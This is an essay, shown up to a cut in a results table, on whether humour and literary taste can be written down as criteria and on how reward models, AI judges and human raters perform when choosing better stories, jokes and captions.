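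The better reply still depends on the person and the situation. Someone who normally values efficiency may want reassurance this time, while somebody else may take sympathy as a sign that things really are bad. The case for the blunt reply is stronger with ten minutes left than with an hour. "Be warm to anxious people" is still a useful rule, and a developer can improve it by adding exceptions, but someone has to recognise when each exception applies. Prohibitions are easier to write, because almost nobody in this position wants a ten-paragraph reply or to be told they should have started earlier.

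### Knowing more than we can tell

People handle such situations every day without a rulebook, which suggests they know something they can't state. Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) is the classic account of this tacit knowledge, best known for the line "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how.

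Polanyi mentions that the police got round this by showing witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features and having them pick the ones that matched. The assembled picture could be a reasonable likeness, although the witnesses still couldn't explain how they had matched the parts to their memory. Comparisons in RLHF work on a similar principle.

According to Polanyi, we can't state such knowledge because we attend *from* the details *to* the whole they form. A pianist who concentrates on their finger movements may struggle to keep playing, and a word repeated with close attention to the tongue and lips soon sounds meaningless. The effect is usually temporary, and Polanyi thought studying the details could improve a performance once the performer had put them back together.

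Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken only because people keep it secret or have never thought to mention it. A magazine's house style might be like this, and a patient interviewer could write it down. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but no rider could work through them in time, though a machine might. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding in traffic requires an understanding with drivers that differs between cities and keeps changing, and Collins argues that people can acquire it only by living among those who share it.

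Humour and tone probably involve all of these, but the collective part looks the hardest to write down. Whether a tease is friendly or a phrase has become a cliché depends on what a group of people currently thinks, so a list of rules would start going out of date as soon as someone finished it.

Taste may still be teachable. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026), an essay on Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for the word "taste", describes how Britain tried to teach it in the 19th century. In 1835 the politician William Ewart argued in Parliament that British manufacturers were losing luxury customers to France because the French had better taste. The inquiry that followed led to publicly funded design schools in London and other manufacturing centres, and to museums such as the V&A. The design schools embraced machines and the Arts and Crafts movement wanted to return to older craft methods, but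 both treated taste as something people could learn.

Collins doubts that machines can acquire collective knowledge, because they don't take part in social life. But they do train on an enormous written record of it. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from both literary criticism and ratings of their answers. Researchers can test how much of a group's taste gets into a model this way.

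### The reasons people give

Raters' explanations of their choices may be too inaccurate to help. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

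Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation explain their choice with a plausible theory of what makes stockings good, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking inward and finding the cause. The study is a harsh test because the stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to find. Someone who chooses between two different jokes might explain the choice better. Still, the result fits Wu's swapping experiment, in which people could justify an answer they had rejected.

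Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggest that these students had focused on whatever was easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

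The experts may not be the right standard for what a student enjoys. Wilson and other colleagues tried to avoid that problem in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to give reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. These were small studies of jam and posters, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect for chatbot answers. But they suggest that collecting written justifications from raters, as Nvidia did, may lead them to favour the answer that is easier to defend.

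Choices made in public have a different weakness. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment with over 14,000 visitors to a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight separate copies of the site, which also showed how often earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song.

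When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, and different songs became hits in different copies. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one copy and 40th in another. Quality had some effect, since the songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well. But nobody could have predicted a song's exact place in the charts from a description of it, however complete. The same is probably true of jokes and stories on sites where readers can see earlier votes.

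### Measuring what written criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's taste written criteria fail to capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals such as upvotes and likes. The judgements come from what people had already done in ordinary life, such as voting for a joke, accepting a paper or putting an article on a homepage. The researchers preferred this to hiring raters, partly because people who know they are being watched tend to express the preferences they can put into words.

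They turned the data into 42 tasks, each of which asks a model to predict which texts people favoured. For every task they aimed to compare three predictors:

- *Programs.* A language model wrote programs that each measure something in the text. For stories, one estimates the shape of the plot from paragraph structure and how densely verbs occur.
- *Programs plus written criteria.* An AI judge, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, also scored each text on criteria stated in words. Those for stories include whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the text aloud.
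- *The full model.* A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the texts together with people's choices, so it could learn patterns that nobody had described. The researchers trained one version that also saw the criterion scores and one that didn't, and used whichever did better.

These roughly match three ways of training a chatbot: verifiable rewards, AI feedback guided by rubrics, and a reward model trained on human choices.

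Success is measured as the probability that a predictor scores a text people favoured above one they didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's result minus the result for programs and written criteria combined.

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt, the full model scored 0.792 at predicting readers' votes, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Programs scored 0.609, which is 37% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Adding written criteria raised the score to 0.665, or 57% of that improvement. The remaining 43%, a gap of 0.127, is what the full model could predict but programs and criteria together could not.

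### Could better criteria close the gap?

A gap like this might only mean that the researchers hadn't found the right criteria, but they searched with four automatic methods and drew on more than 53,000 criteria from existing rubrics and professional guidance. For story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score was levelling off at about 0.668.

They also estimated the value of criteria they had missed, with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If μ is the share of the latest round's proposals that were new, then:

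value still missing ≤ gain from the latest round × μ / (1 − μ)

If the latest round raised the score by 0.01 and half its proposals were new, the criteria still missing should add at most another 0.01. This estimate assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first, so one rare but very useful criterion could make it too low. For story votes, that criterion would have to raise the score at least 22 times as much as the best round of searching did. For joke votes, it might need to raise the score only about as much as the best round did, so the estimate for jokes is much less secure.

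A more capable judge also seemed unlikely to close the gap. The researchers estimated that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 to the criteria's score on any task. The judge they used was given more of each story than the full model was, so it wasn't short of text.

The opposite worry is that the full model did well by relying on cues unrelated to what readers like. Votes depend on things like the time of posting, and a model can pick up traces of these in the text. The researchers listed cues they considered spurious and removed the part of the full model's score that those cues could predict. For stories, these included the number of blank lines and quotation marks. With the effect of 70 cues removed, the model still scored 0.737, well above the criteria. Story votes passed both checks and are the study's best evidence that readers share preferences that are hard to write down.

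This correction was severe, and the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only 3 of the 13 tasks where Spangher and colleagues tried it. The correction also removes real quality when quality correlates with one of the cues, as when a longer story is also better. They therefore treat the other ten results as uninformative about the gap.

### Jokes turned out easier to describe than stories

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. On r/Jokes, a Reddit forum where people vote on jokes, they found that written criteria did most of the work:

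| | Story votes | Joke votes |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.634 |
| Programs plus written criteria | 0.665 | 0.721 |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.760 |
| Share of predictable signal captured by programs | 37% | 52% |
| Share captured by programs plus written criteria | 57% | 85% |

The most useful criteria for jokes were how shareable a joke was and how well it misled the reader before the reveal. The criteria also worked outside Reddit, capturing about 88% of what the full model could predict for jokes that the staff of a television comedy show picked from a hashtag game.

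Programs did worse, capturing only about 34% of what the criteria could predict across humour as a whole, the lowest share of the seven fields. Nobody has a formula that detects misdirection, even though it is easy to name.

E. B. White wrote in 1941 that humour can be dissected like a frog, "but the thing dies in the process". The joke results don't contradict this, because White was describing how explaining a joke spoils the pleasure of it. A critic who no longer enjoys a joke after analysing it may still predict correctly that other people will like it.

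The 85% is only a share of what one fairly small model could predict, which is far from everything that makes a joke funny. A larger full model might predict more from the text, which would lower the share. The AI judge was also nearly four times the size of the full model, so it may have understood jokes that the full model didn't. In a separate test on the same forum, the score fell from 0.752 to 0.679 when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the criteria instead. Part of that drop may have occurred because the team had used the larger judge when searching for criteria.

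Humour, taste and tone can therefore be written down only in a loose sense, because a criterion such as "misdirects the reader, then reveals" is useful only to a judge that already gets the joke. Sibley would probably have agreed, since he thought critics help people see a quality by pointing to it, which works only for people able to see it. Spangher and colleagues mention a similar case among food-safety inspectors, who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Adding more rules didn't help much, but having inspectors review one another's work did.

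The check for spurious cues also leaves the joke result uncertain. After the researchers removed 58 cues, the full model's score fell to 0.641, below the 0.721 for written criteria, so they can't be sure that jokes have an articulability gap at all. Yet the leading cues measured how closely a joke resembled stock material that people had heard before, and familiarity affects whether people laugh. Treating familiarity as spurious is reasonable in a study of text quality, but it removes part of what the audience was responding to.

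### Crowds, experts and the number of judges

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable signal in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Even in mathematics, people's choices depended on more than correctness, as programs that checked for it barely predicted which answer a person would accept on a forum.

Experts' selections from a pool, such as prizes, were the easiest judgements to put into words, and crowd votes were the hardest. In peer review, criteria captured 64% of the predictable signal for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks).

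Spangher and colleagues read this as support for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. It is suggestive, but other explanations also fit. Prize juries often have to defend their choices to one another, which would favour qualities they can name, as in the jam experiment. Some of the expert tasks were also hard for every predictor. On one list of the year's best short fiction, the full model had no advantage over the criteria (0.593 against 0.605), but it had only about 1,600 stories to learn from and may have failed to learn the editors' taste.

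Two people then read 50 texts per task that the full model scored high and the criteria scored low, and described what set them apart. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. These qualities are easy to name in a rubric, but it is harder to specify what would make the next story original. When the team tried to turn such observations into new criteria, none closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

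### When the criteria choose the winner

The gap affects which texts are chosen when someone relies on the criteria. The team looked at groups of texts, such as stories written for the same prompt, in which people had favoured only some. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model's top choice was a favoured text more often than the criteria's top choice was. For stories, the full model's success rate was about 6 percentage points higher, and when the two disagreed, it was right about one and a half times as often as the criteria.

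They also used both predictors to rank stories by language models and some by people. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22.

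On average across the pools tested, the texts the full model scored highest ranked above about 70% of the others on the written criteria, while the texts that scored highest on the criteria ranked above only about 60% under the full model. This hints that training a chatbot on written criteria would lose some of the unstated preference, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody judged these generated texts, so both predictors could have been wrong, and the team did not train a model with reinforcement learning.

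The researchers are also careful about the word "tacit" in their title. They define the gap as whatever the full model learned that the criteria missed, and they tried to rule out other explanations. That doesn't prove the gap is the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi or Collins had in mind. All the criteria came from automatic searches or existing lists, so an experienced editor or comedian might write a better rubric for the task. The researchers also trained the full model only once for most tasks, which makes small gaps less reliable than large ones.

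### When a description is enough

Other research suggests that people's descriptions of their own tastes can be surprisingly useful. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, describe someone who loves crisp textures and tart flavours but avoids fruit with pits. That description is enough to rank an apple above a banana and a banana above a cherry. It also covers fruit the person hasn't mentioned, such as a date, which should rank below the cherry because it has a pit and isn't tart. GPT-4o put all four in that order.

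They tested the idea on 781 people who do online tasks for money. Each person wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them, and then ranked 50 tasks. A language model given only the description estimated how much the person would value each task, and its estimates correlated strongly with the rankings. The correlation was stronger for people who put more effort into ranking. Most people sorted their favourites and left many of the other tasks in their original random order, so the rankings were an imperfect record of what they wanted.

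*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions from written profiles of people's preferences with predictions from records of their past choices. Such records are usually used for collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. The written profiles gave much better predictions for people with little history, and remained competitive as the histories grew. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had earlier found that language models could make competitive recommendations from written preferences when they had little other data.

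These findings can be reconciled with Nisbett and Wilson's because the people in these studies had an easier task than the shoppers choosing stockings. They described what they generally like, which people can learn by observing themselves, and didn't have to explain what had caused a particular choice. The online tasks also differed in ways that are easy to put into words, such as pay, length and type of work. A fondness for dry humour is just as easy to state, and stating it would help a chatbot avoid puns. It would help much less in choosing between two dry jokes, which is the kind of judgement Sibley and Polanyi were writing about.

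Cruz and colleagues also had a language model convert each written profile into a short table of features, which kept most of the profile's predictive value. The best predictions came from combining the profiles, the tables and the records of past choices, so the records contained information that the descriptions left out.

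## How well do reward models and AI judges pick the better joke or story?

Developers increasingly use language models to apply criteria such as "misleads the reader, then reveals". Besides ordinary reward models, which output a single number, they now use generative reward models and AI judges with rubrics.

### Two newer kinds of grader

An AI judge is a general language model asked to score or compare answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for it to apply. Suppose a rubric for printer jokes gives 3 points if the joke is surprising, 2 if most people won't have heard it and 1 if it is about a printer. "My printer can smell a deadline" might get all 6. The paper-jam joke gets 4 if the judge finds the pun surprising and 1 if it doesn't, so the result depends mostly on the judge's idea of surprise.

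A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. It might write that the paper-jam pun is very old, then choose the deadline joke. Developers train it on comparisons, for example by rewarding any reasoning that ends in the rater's choice. Some generative reward models write only "A" or "B", without giving reasons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early large-scale use of AI feedback. A language model compared pairs of answers for harmlessness according to written principles, and an ordinary reward model was trained on its choices. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Zheng and others showed in 2023 that capable models could evaluate chatbots at scale, though with systematic biases. Reward models that write out their reasons followed in 2024. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used checklists written for each prompt as the reward in reinforcement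 learning on medical and scientific questions. Some newer graders combine written reasoning with prompt-specific criteria. For example, the reward model in *UniCreative* (2026) writes its own criteria for each creative request before comparing the answers.

### Stories without obvious mistakes

In many tests of reward models, the worse answer contains an error, so a model can do well without any taste. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove that clue with WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing from poems to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and software discarded about 15% of them for serious errors of grammar or fact or for ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to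 publish. A pair went into the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by a point or more.

Guessing gives 50%:

| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models | 47% to 63% | 51% to 56% |
| Three generative reward models | 57%, 63% and 82% | 50%, 63% and 73% |
| Fourteen AI judges, with no special training | 46% to 69% | 42% to 63% |

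Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% and AI judges 53.9%. The three generative reward models averaged about 65% across the two languages. Ying and colleagues contrast the first two figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the English score of only one of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

Although the judges' average was near 50%, at least one wasn't choosing at random. OpenAI's o3 scored 42% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low to be bad luck with 600 pairs. Something must have influenced its choices, perhaps the order of the texts or preferences that differed from the annotators'.

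Scores also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts. Some of this variation is noise, because the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems. Still, 13 of the 14 judges did worse than guessing on the English scripts. In the "funny" category, mostly memes, fan fiction and other internet humour, the judges scored between 40.5% and 58.5% in English, and the best generative reward model scored 73%.

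The pairs are only loosely matched for length, though Ying and colleagues describe them as matched. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of that difference (the medians are 962 and 792), but a grader that chose the longer text every time might still have beaten guessing.

Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight on a sample from the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, or 57% with a rubric. The others scored between 51% and 64%, and none of them improved with a rubric.

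When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-5.2 switched its choice in 46% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62%. A judge that switches is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%, the same as guessing. The overall scores therefore imply that when the judges kept their choice, GPT-5.2 was right about 55% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 72%. Asking twice and keeping only the consistent verdicts would help a good deal with some judges.

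### Stories that Reddit readers voted for

AI judges do better at predicting which human-written stories get more votes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, each pair written for the same prompt, and asked AI judges which story had more upvotes. Guessing gives 50%. The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 73%, GPT-4.1 got 70%, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 58%. The same Llama model, trained as an ordinary reward model on about 44,000 other pairs, got 78%. The best generative reward model, which answered with only a letter, did about as well.

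Several differences between the tests could explain the judges' higher scores. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on other data and kept the one that worked best for each family of models. Stories by many people also probably differ more from one another than texts by language models do.

A further experiment suggests that AI-written stories are harder to judge. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. The reward model's training carried over to AI writing to some extent, but 57% is low for a comparison between the stories it ranked first and last out of 64.

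### Picking the funnier caption

The *New Yorker* regularly publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in over 6,000 suggestions. Visitors to a website rate these as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, which produces a ranking. Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into a test for AI in 2022, and Jifan Zhang and colleagues added a collection of 250 million ratings in 2024. *Anamnesis* (2026) reproduces one pair from Hessel's test: "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." The second won, though someone could easily prefer the first.

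In those early studies, versions of GPT-4 could tell a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000th about 67% of the time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, raised this to 82%. They corrected the written descriptions of the cartoons, nearly a quarter of which contained mistakes, and had OpenAI's o1-preview explain each caption. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 contests and tested it on 100 others. They also gave five well-known figures in the caption-contest world a similar test:

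| | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30s against 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82% | 63% |
| Experts, average | 78% | 62% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85% | 68% |

The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, and they saw the cartoons while the models read descriptions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gain from fine-tuning is much clearer. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a lawyer, a literature student or Bob Mankoff, who created the contest, added at most 3 points. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) likewise found that models trained on joke comparisons predicted people's choices more reliably than a language model asked which joke was better.

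Newer general models have improved only a little on captions. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), o3, working from the images, scored 69% on the easier contrast and 55% on the harder one.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the party game Cards Against Humanity. In each of 4,947 rounds, a person had picked the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models matched that pick between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Choosing whichever of the ten cards had won most often in other games, without reading the sentence, matched it 19% of the time.

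The models agreed with one another much more often than with people, in 21% to 45% of rounds. All five chose jokes about the body more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly, and all five chose fewer about politics or identity. Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often a second person would have made the same choice. Differences between people may therefore explain much of the low scores, but they don't explain why the models did worse than a simple count of popular cards.

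### Does it help to reason first?

The studies seem to contradict one another about whether a grader should think before it chooses:

| Study | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit stories | Reward model learned to imitate GPT-4.1's reasons | 78% → 72% |
| Zhou and colleagues, captions | GPT-4o read explanations by GPT-4o | 73% → 71% |
| Zhou and colleagues, captions | GPT-4o read explanations by o1-preview | 73% → 76% |
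| Vural and colleagues, captions | Small model told to think step by step | 55% → 55% |
| Vural and colleagues, captions | Small model trained on a captionist's way of reasoning | 55% → 64% |

The source of the reasoning explains much of the disagreement. An explanation helps if it identifies what makes the caption funny, and Mankoff's team judged that o1-preview's did so more than 85% of the time. A model that imitates another model's reasons may also pick up its preferences. GPT-4.1 predicted Reddit votes correctly only 70% of the time, so copying GPT-4.1 could add little to a reward model that could reach 78% on its own.

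*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared several ways to teach reasoning to a 4-billion-parameter judge of stories. The untrained judge scored 60%. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 65%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83%. Reinforcement learning rewarded whatever reasoning led to the right verdict, so no one had to specify what good reasoning about a story looks like.

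Part of that gain came from learning the preferences in the data, because judges trained to answer with only a letter also improved a lot. The reasoning judges were still more accurate at every size tested. But the verdicts counted as correct came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes 79% of the time. A model's preferences may be more consistent than people's and so easier to learn.

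WritingPreferenceBench is weaker evidence that reasoning helps models judge writing than its headline result suggests. The generative and ordinary reward models differed in training data and starting model as well as in whether they reasoned. Two of the three generative models scored between 50% and 63% even though they reasoned. The general judges built to reason did no better than the others.

### A preference for AI writing

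AI judges may also be biased towards AI-written stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores from people and a language model on 11 aspects of creativity in stories. The model strongly favoured AI-written stories, a preference that did not match the human ratings. On some aspects, it gave every AI story the same score, whichever model wrote it.

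*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found a similar preference when Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared sections of real academic papers with versions written by the two models. They favoured the AI versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. Rubrics written by a language model also favoured the AI versions. The researchers then adjusted the rubrics until they scored a training set of expert-written sections higher, and the new rubrics favoured the human versions of other papers too. This shows that a rubric can apply a particular group's standard to new texts. The researchers assumed that expert writing should win, so the result doesn't prove that the AI sections were worse.

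The cause of the bias is unclear. One possible cause is that the training that makes a model's own writing predictable also makes it favour predictable writing as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared versions of the same models from before and after post-training and found that post-training hardly increased this preference. However, when asked which story was more "creative", every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that both base models passed. With scrambled text, some kept choosing the same position.

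### How good is the human yardstick?

All these scores measure agreement with human verdicts, so they are only as informative as those verdicts. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied how far professional readers agree about bad writing. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI text, and grouped the answers into seven faults, including irrelevance, thin content and the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they said whether it was slop and then marked the faulty passages.

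The editors largely agreed about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked. But they agreed on whether a text was slop only about as often as chance would predict, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa can look too low when one label is rare, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure that allows for this was also low (0.07 to 0.21). They agreed somewhat more on news. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be called slop, so the faults did matter to the verdict. The editors seem to have differed over how many faults, or which ones, make a text bad.

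Automatic measures correlated only weakly with the editors' verdicts. The best combination of measures, based on sentence structure, scored a slop text higher than a non-slop text 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had the editors' full guide, yet they labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. The editors barely agreed with one another either, so this isn't strong evidence against the models.

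GPT-5 also did badly on the marked passages, which are a fairer test. The editors had marked faults in 82% of the news articles. When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it flagged 80% of the articles. The editors had marked about 81% of those, but flagging articles at random would do as well. Within the articles, the passages it flagged rarely overlapped with the editors'. People without expertise may not be a better standard. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, found that both crowd workers and models struggled to pick out poor texts, and that the models did better overall.

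Votes are plentiful, but they partly measure exposure. A story posted early has longer to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the story with more votes had been posted later. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a vote gap of at least 25%, and they removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. A small reward model trained without the time correction levelled off at 65% accuracy on the corrected test, despite having nine times as much data. One trained with the time correction but not the length correction reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

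No such filter removes the influence of visible votes. In Salganik's music experiment, different songs became hits in different groups of listeners who could see what others in their group had downloaded. This kind of influence limits how well any grader can predict votes from the text alone. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 78% on one set of LitBench pairs, and Raychev and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached 79% on another, so the limit may not be far above that.

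Experts and crowds can also prefer different captions. Vural and colleagues tested a professional captionist on pairs built from the contest's finalists, and the captionist got every one right. On captions ranked by the crowd, the same person scored 60% on the easier contrast and 40% on the harder one, while 21 non-experts averaged 55% and 52%. Vural and colleagues attribute this to a known difference between editors, who value originality and craft, and voters, who prefer jokes that more people will get. One person's score is weak evidence, and the five experts in the earlier study averaged 78% on much the same easy contrast. But even Mankoff disagreed with the crowd on about one pair in seven when choosing between its favourite caption and one it had ranked 1,000th. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's "expert-level" accuracy means only that it predicts the crowd's votes about as well as Mankoff does.

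## What happens when models are trained to write well or be funny?

A grader that compares two stories for one request isn't shown what the model wrote for other requests, so it can't penalise the model for writing nearly the same story for everyone. Models trained on preferences do tend to repeat themselves in this way.

### Why the answers become alike

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's summaries much less varied than imitation alone did. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a similar result from Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers that all meant the same thing. Some of this agreement is welcome because TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, but it's less welcome when people ask for a story.

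Some models can hardly vary their answers even on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the favourite led by over 14 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of more than a million to one. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, but doubling it would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

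Fiction by language models has recognisable habits, such as recurring character names. Google's Gemma models are known for Elara, and other models for Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Some of the sameness therefore comes from the examples a model is trained to imitate, regardless of what raters prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a related problem, that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions.

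People who write with AI can also end up sounding alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. But the same paper reports that with some models and datasets, the outputs vary more than the texts they are meant to match.

### A preference for the familiar

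One explanation is that raters like text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Zhang and others, calls this typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises the finding that raters tend to favour whichever of two answers is more probable under a base model, even when both are equally correct.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how training can magnify a mild bias of this kind. Suppose a reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that its score has two parts:

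r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here α is how strongly raters favour familiar text, and the reference model's probabilities serve as the measure of familiarity. Putting this score into the formula gives a policy proportional to:

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Training raises each original probability to a power greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Take three equally good printer jokes, with invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The power is then 6:

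| | Before training | After training | Raters who prefer the paper-jam joke to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-jam joke | 50% | 95% | – |
| Another pun | 30% | 4% | 56% |
| Deadline joke | 20% | 0.4% | 61% |

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct the raters' bias toward familiar wording, because the reward model already predicts their choices correctly. The bias may do little harm in a summary, where familiar wording is often clearer. It's a bigger problem for jokes, which need some surprise.

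Zhang and others propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each, then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." This can recover variety the model still has, but it doesn't make the individual jokes funnier.

### Training on screenwriters' choices

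In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tried to improve stories by first building a better grader. They had more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, and professional screenwriters had chosen the better continuation in each pair.

The screenwriters' choices came without reasons, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write some. The team kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever story it was shown first, and trained the grader to imitate them. It then used reinforcement learning to train the grader on the remaining pairs, plus others on which several leading models agreed. The largest grader, with 32 billion parameters, matched the screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.

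The model being trained was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on story text. It was first trained to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained with GRPO against the grader. Because the grader could only compare continuations, the team picked one from each group at random as the reference. Each of the others received a reward of +1 if the grader preferred it to the reference and −1 if the grader preferred the reference.

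People then compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| Trained writer compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model after imitation only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
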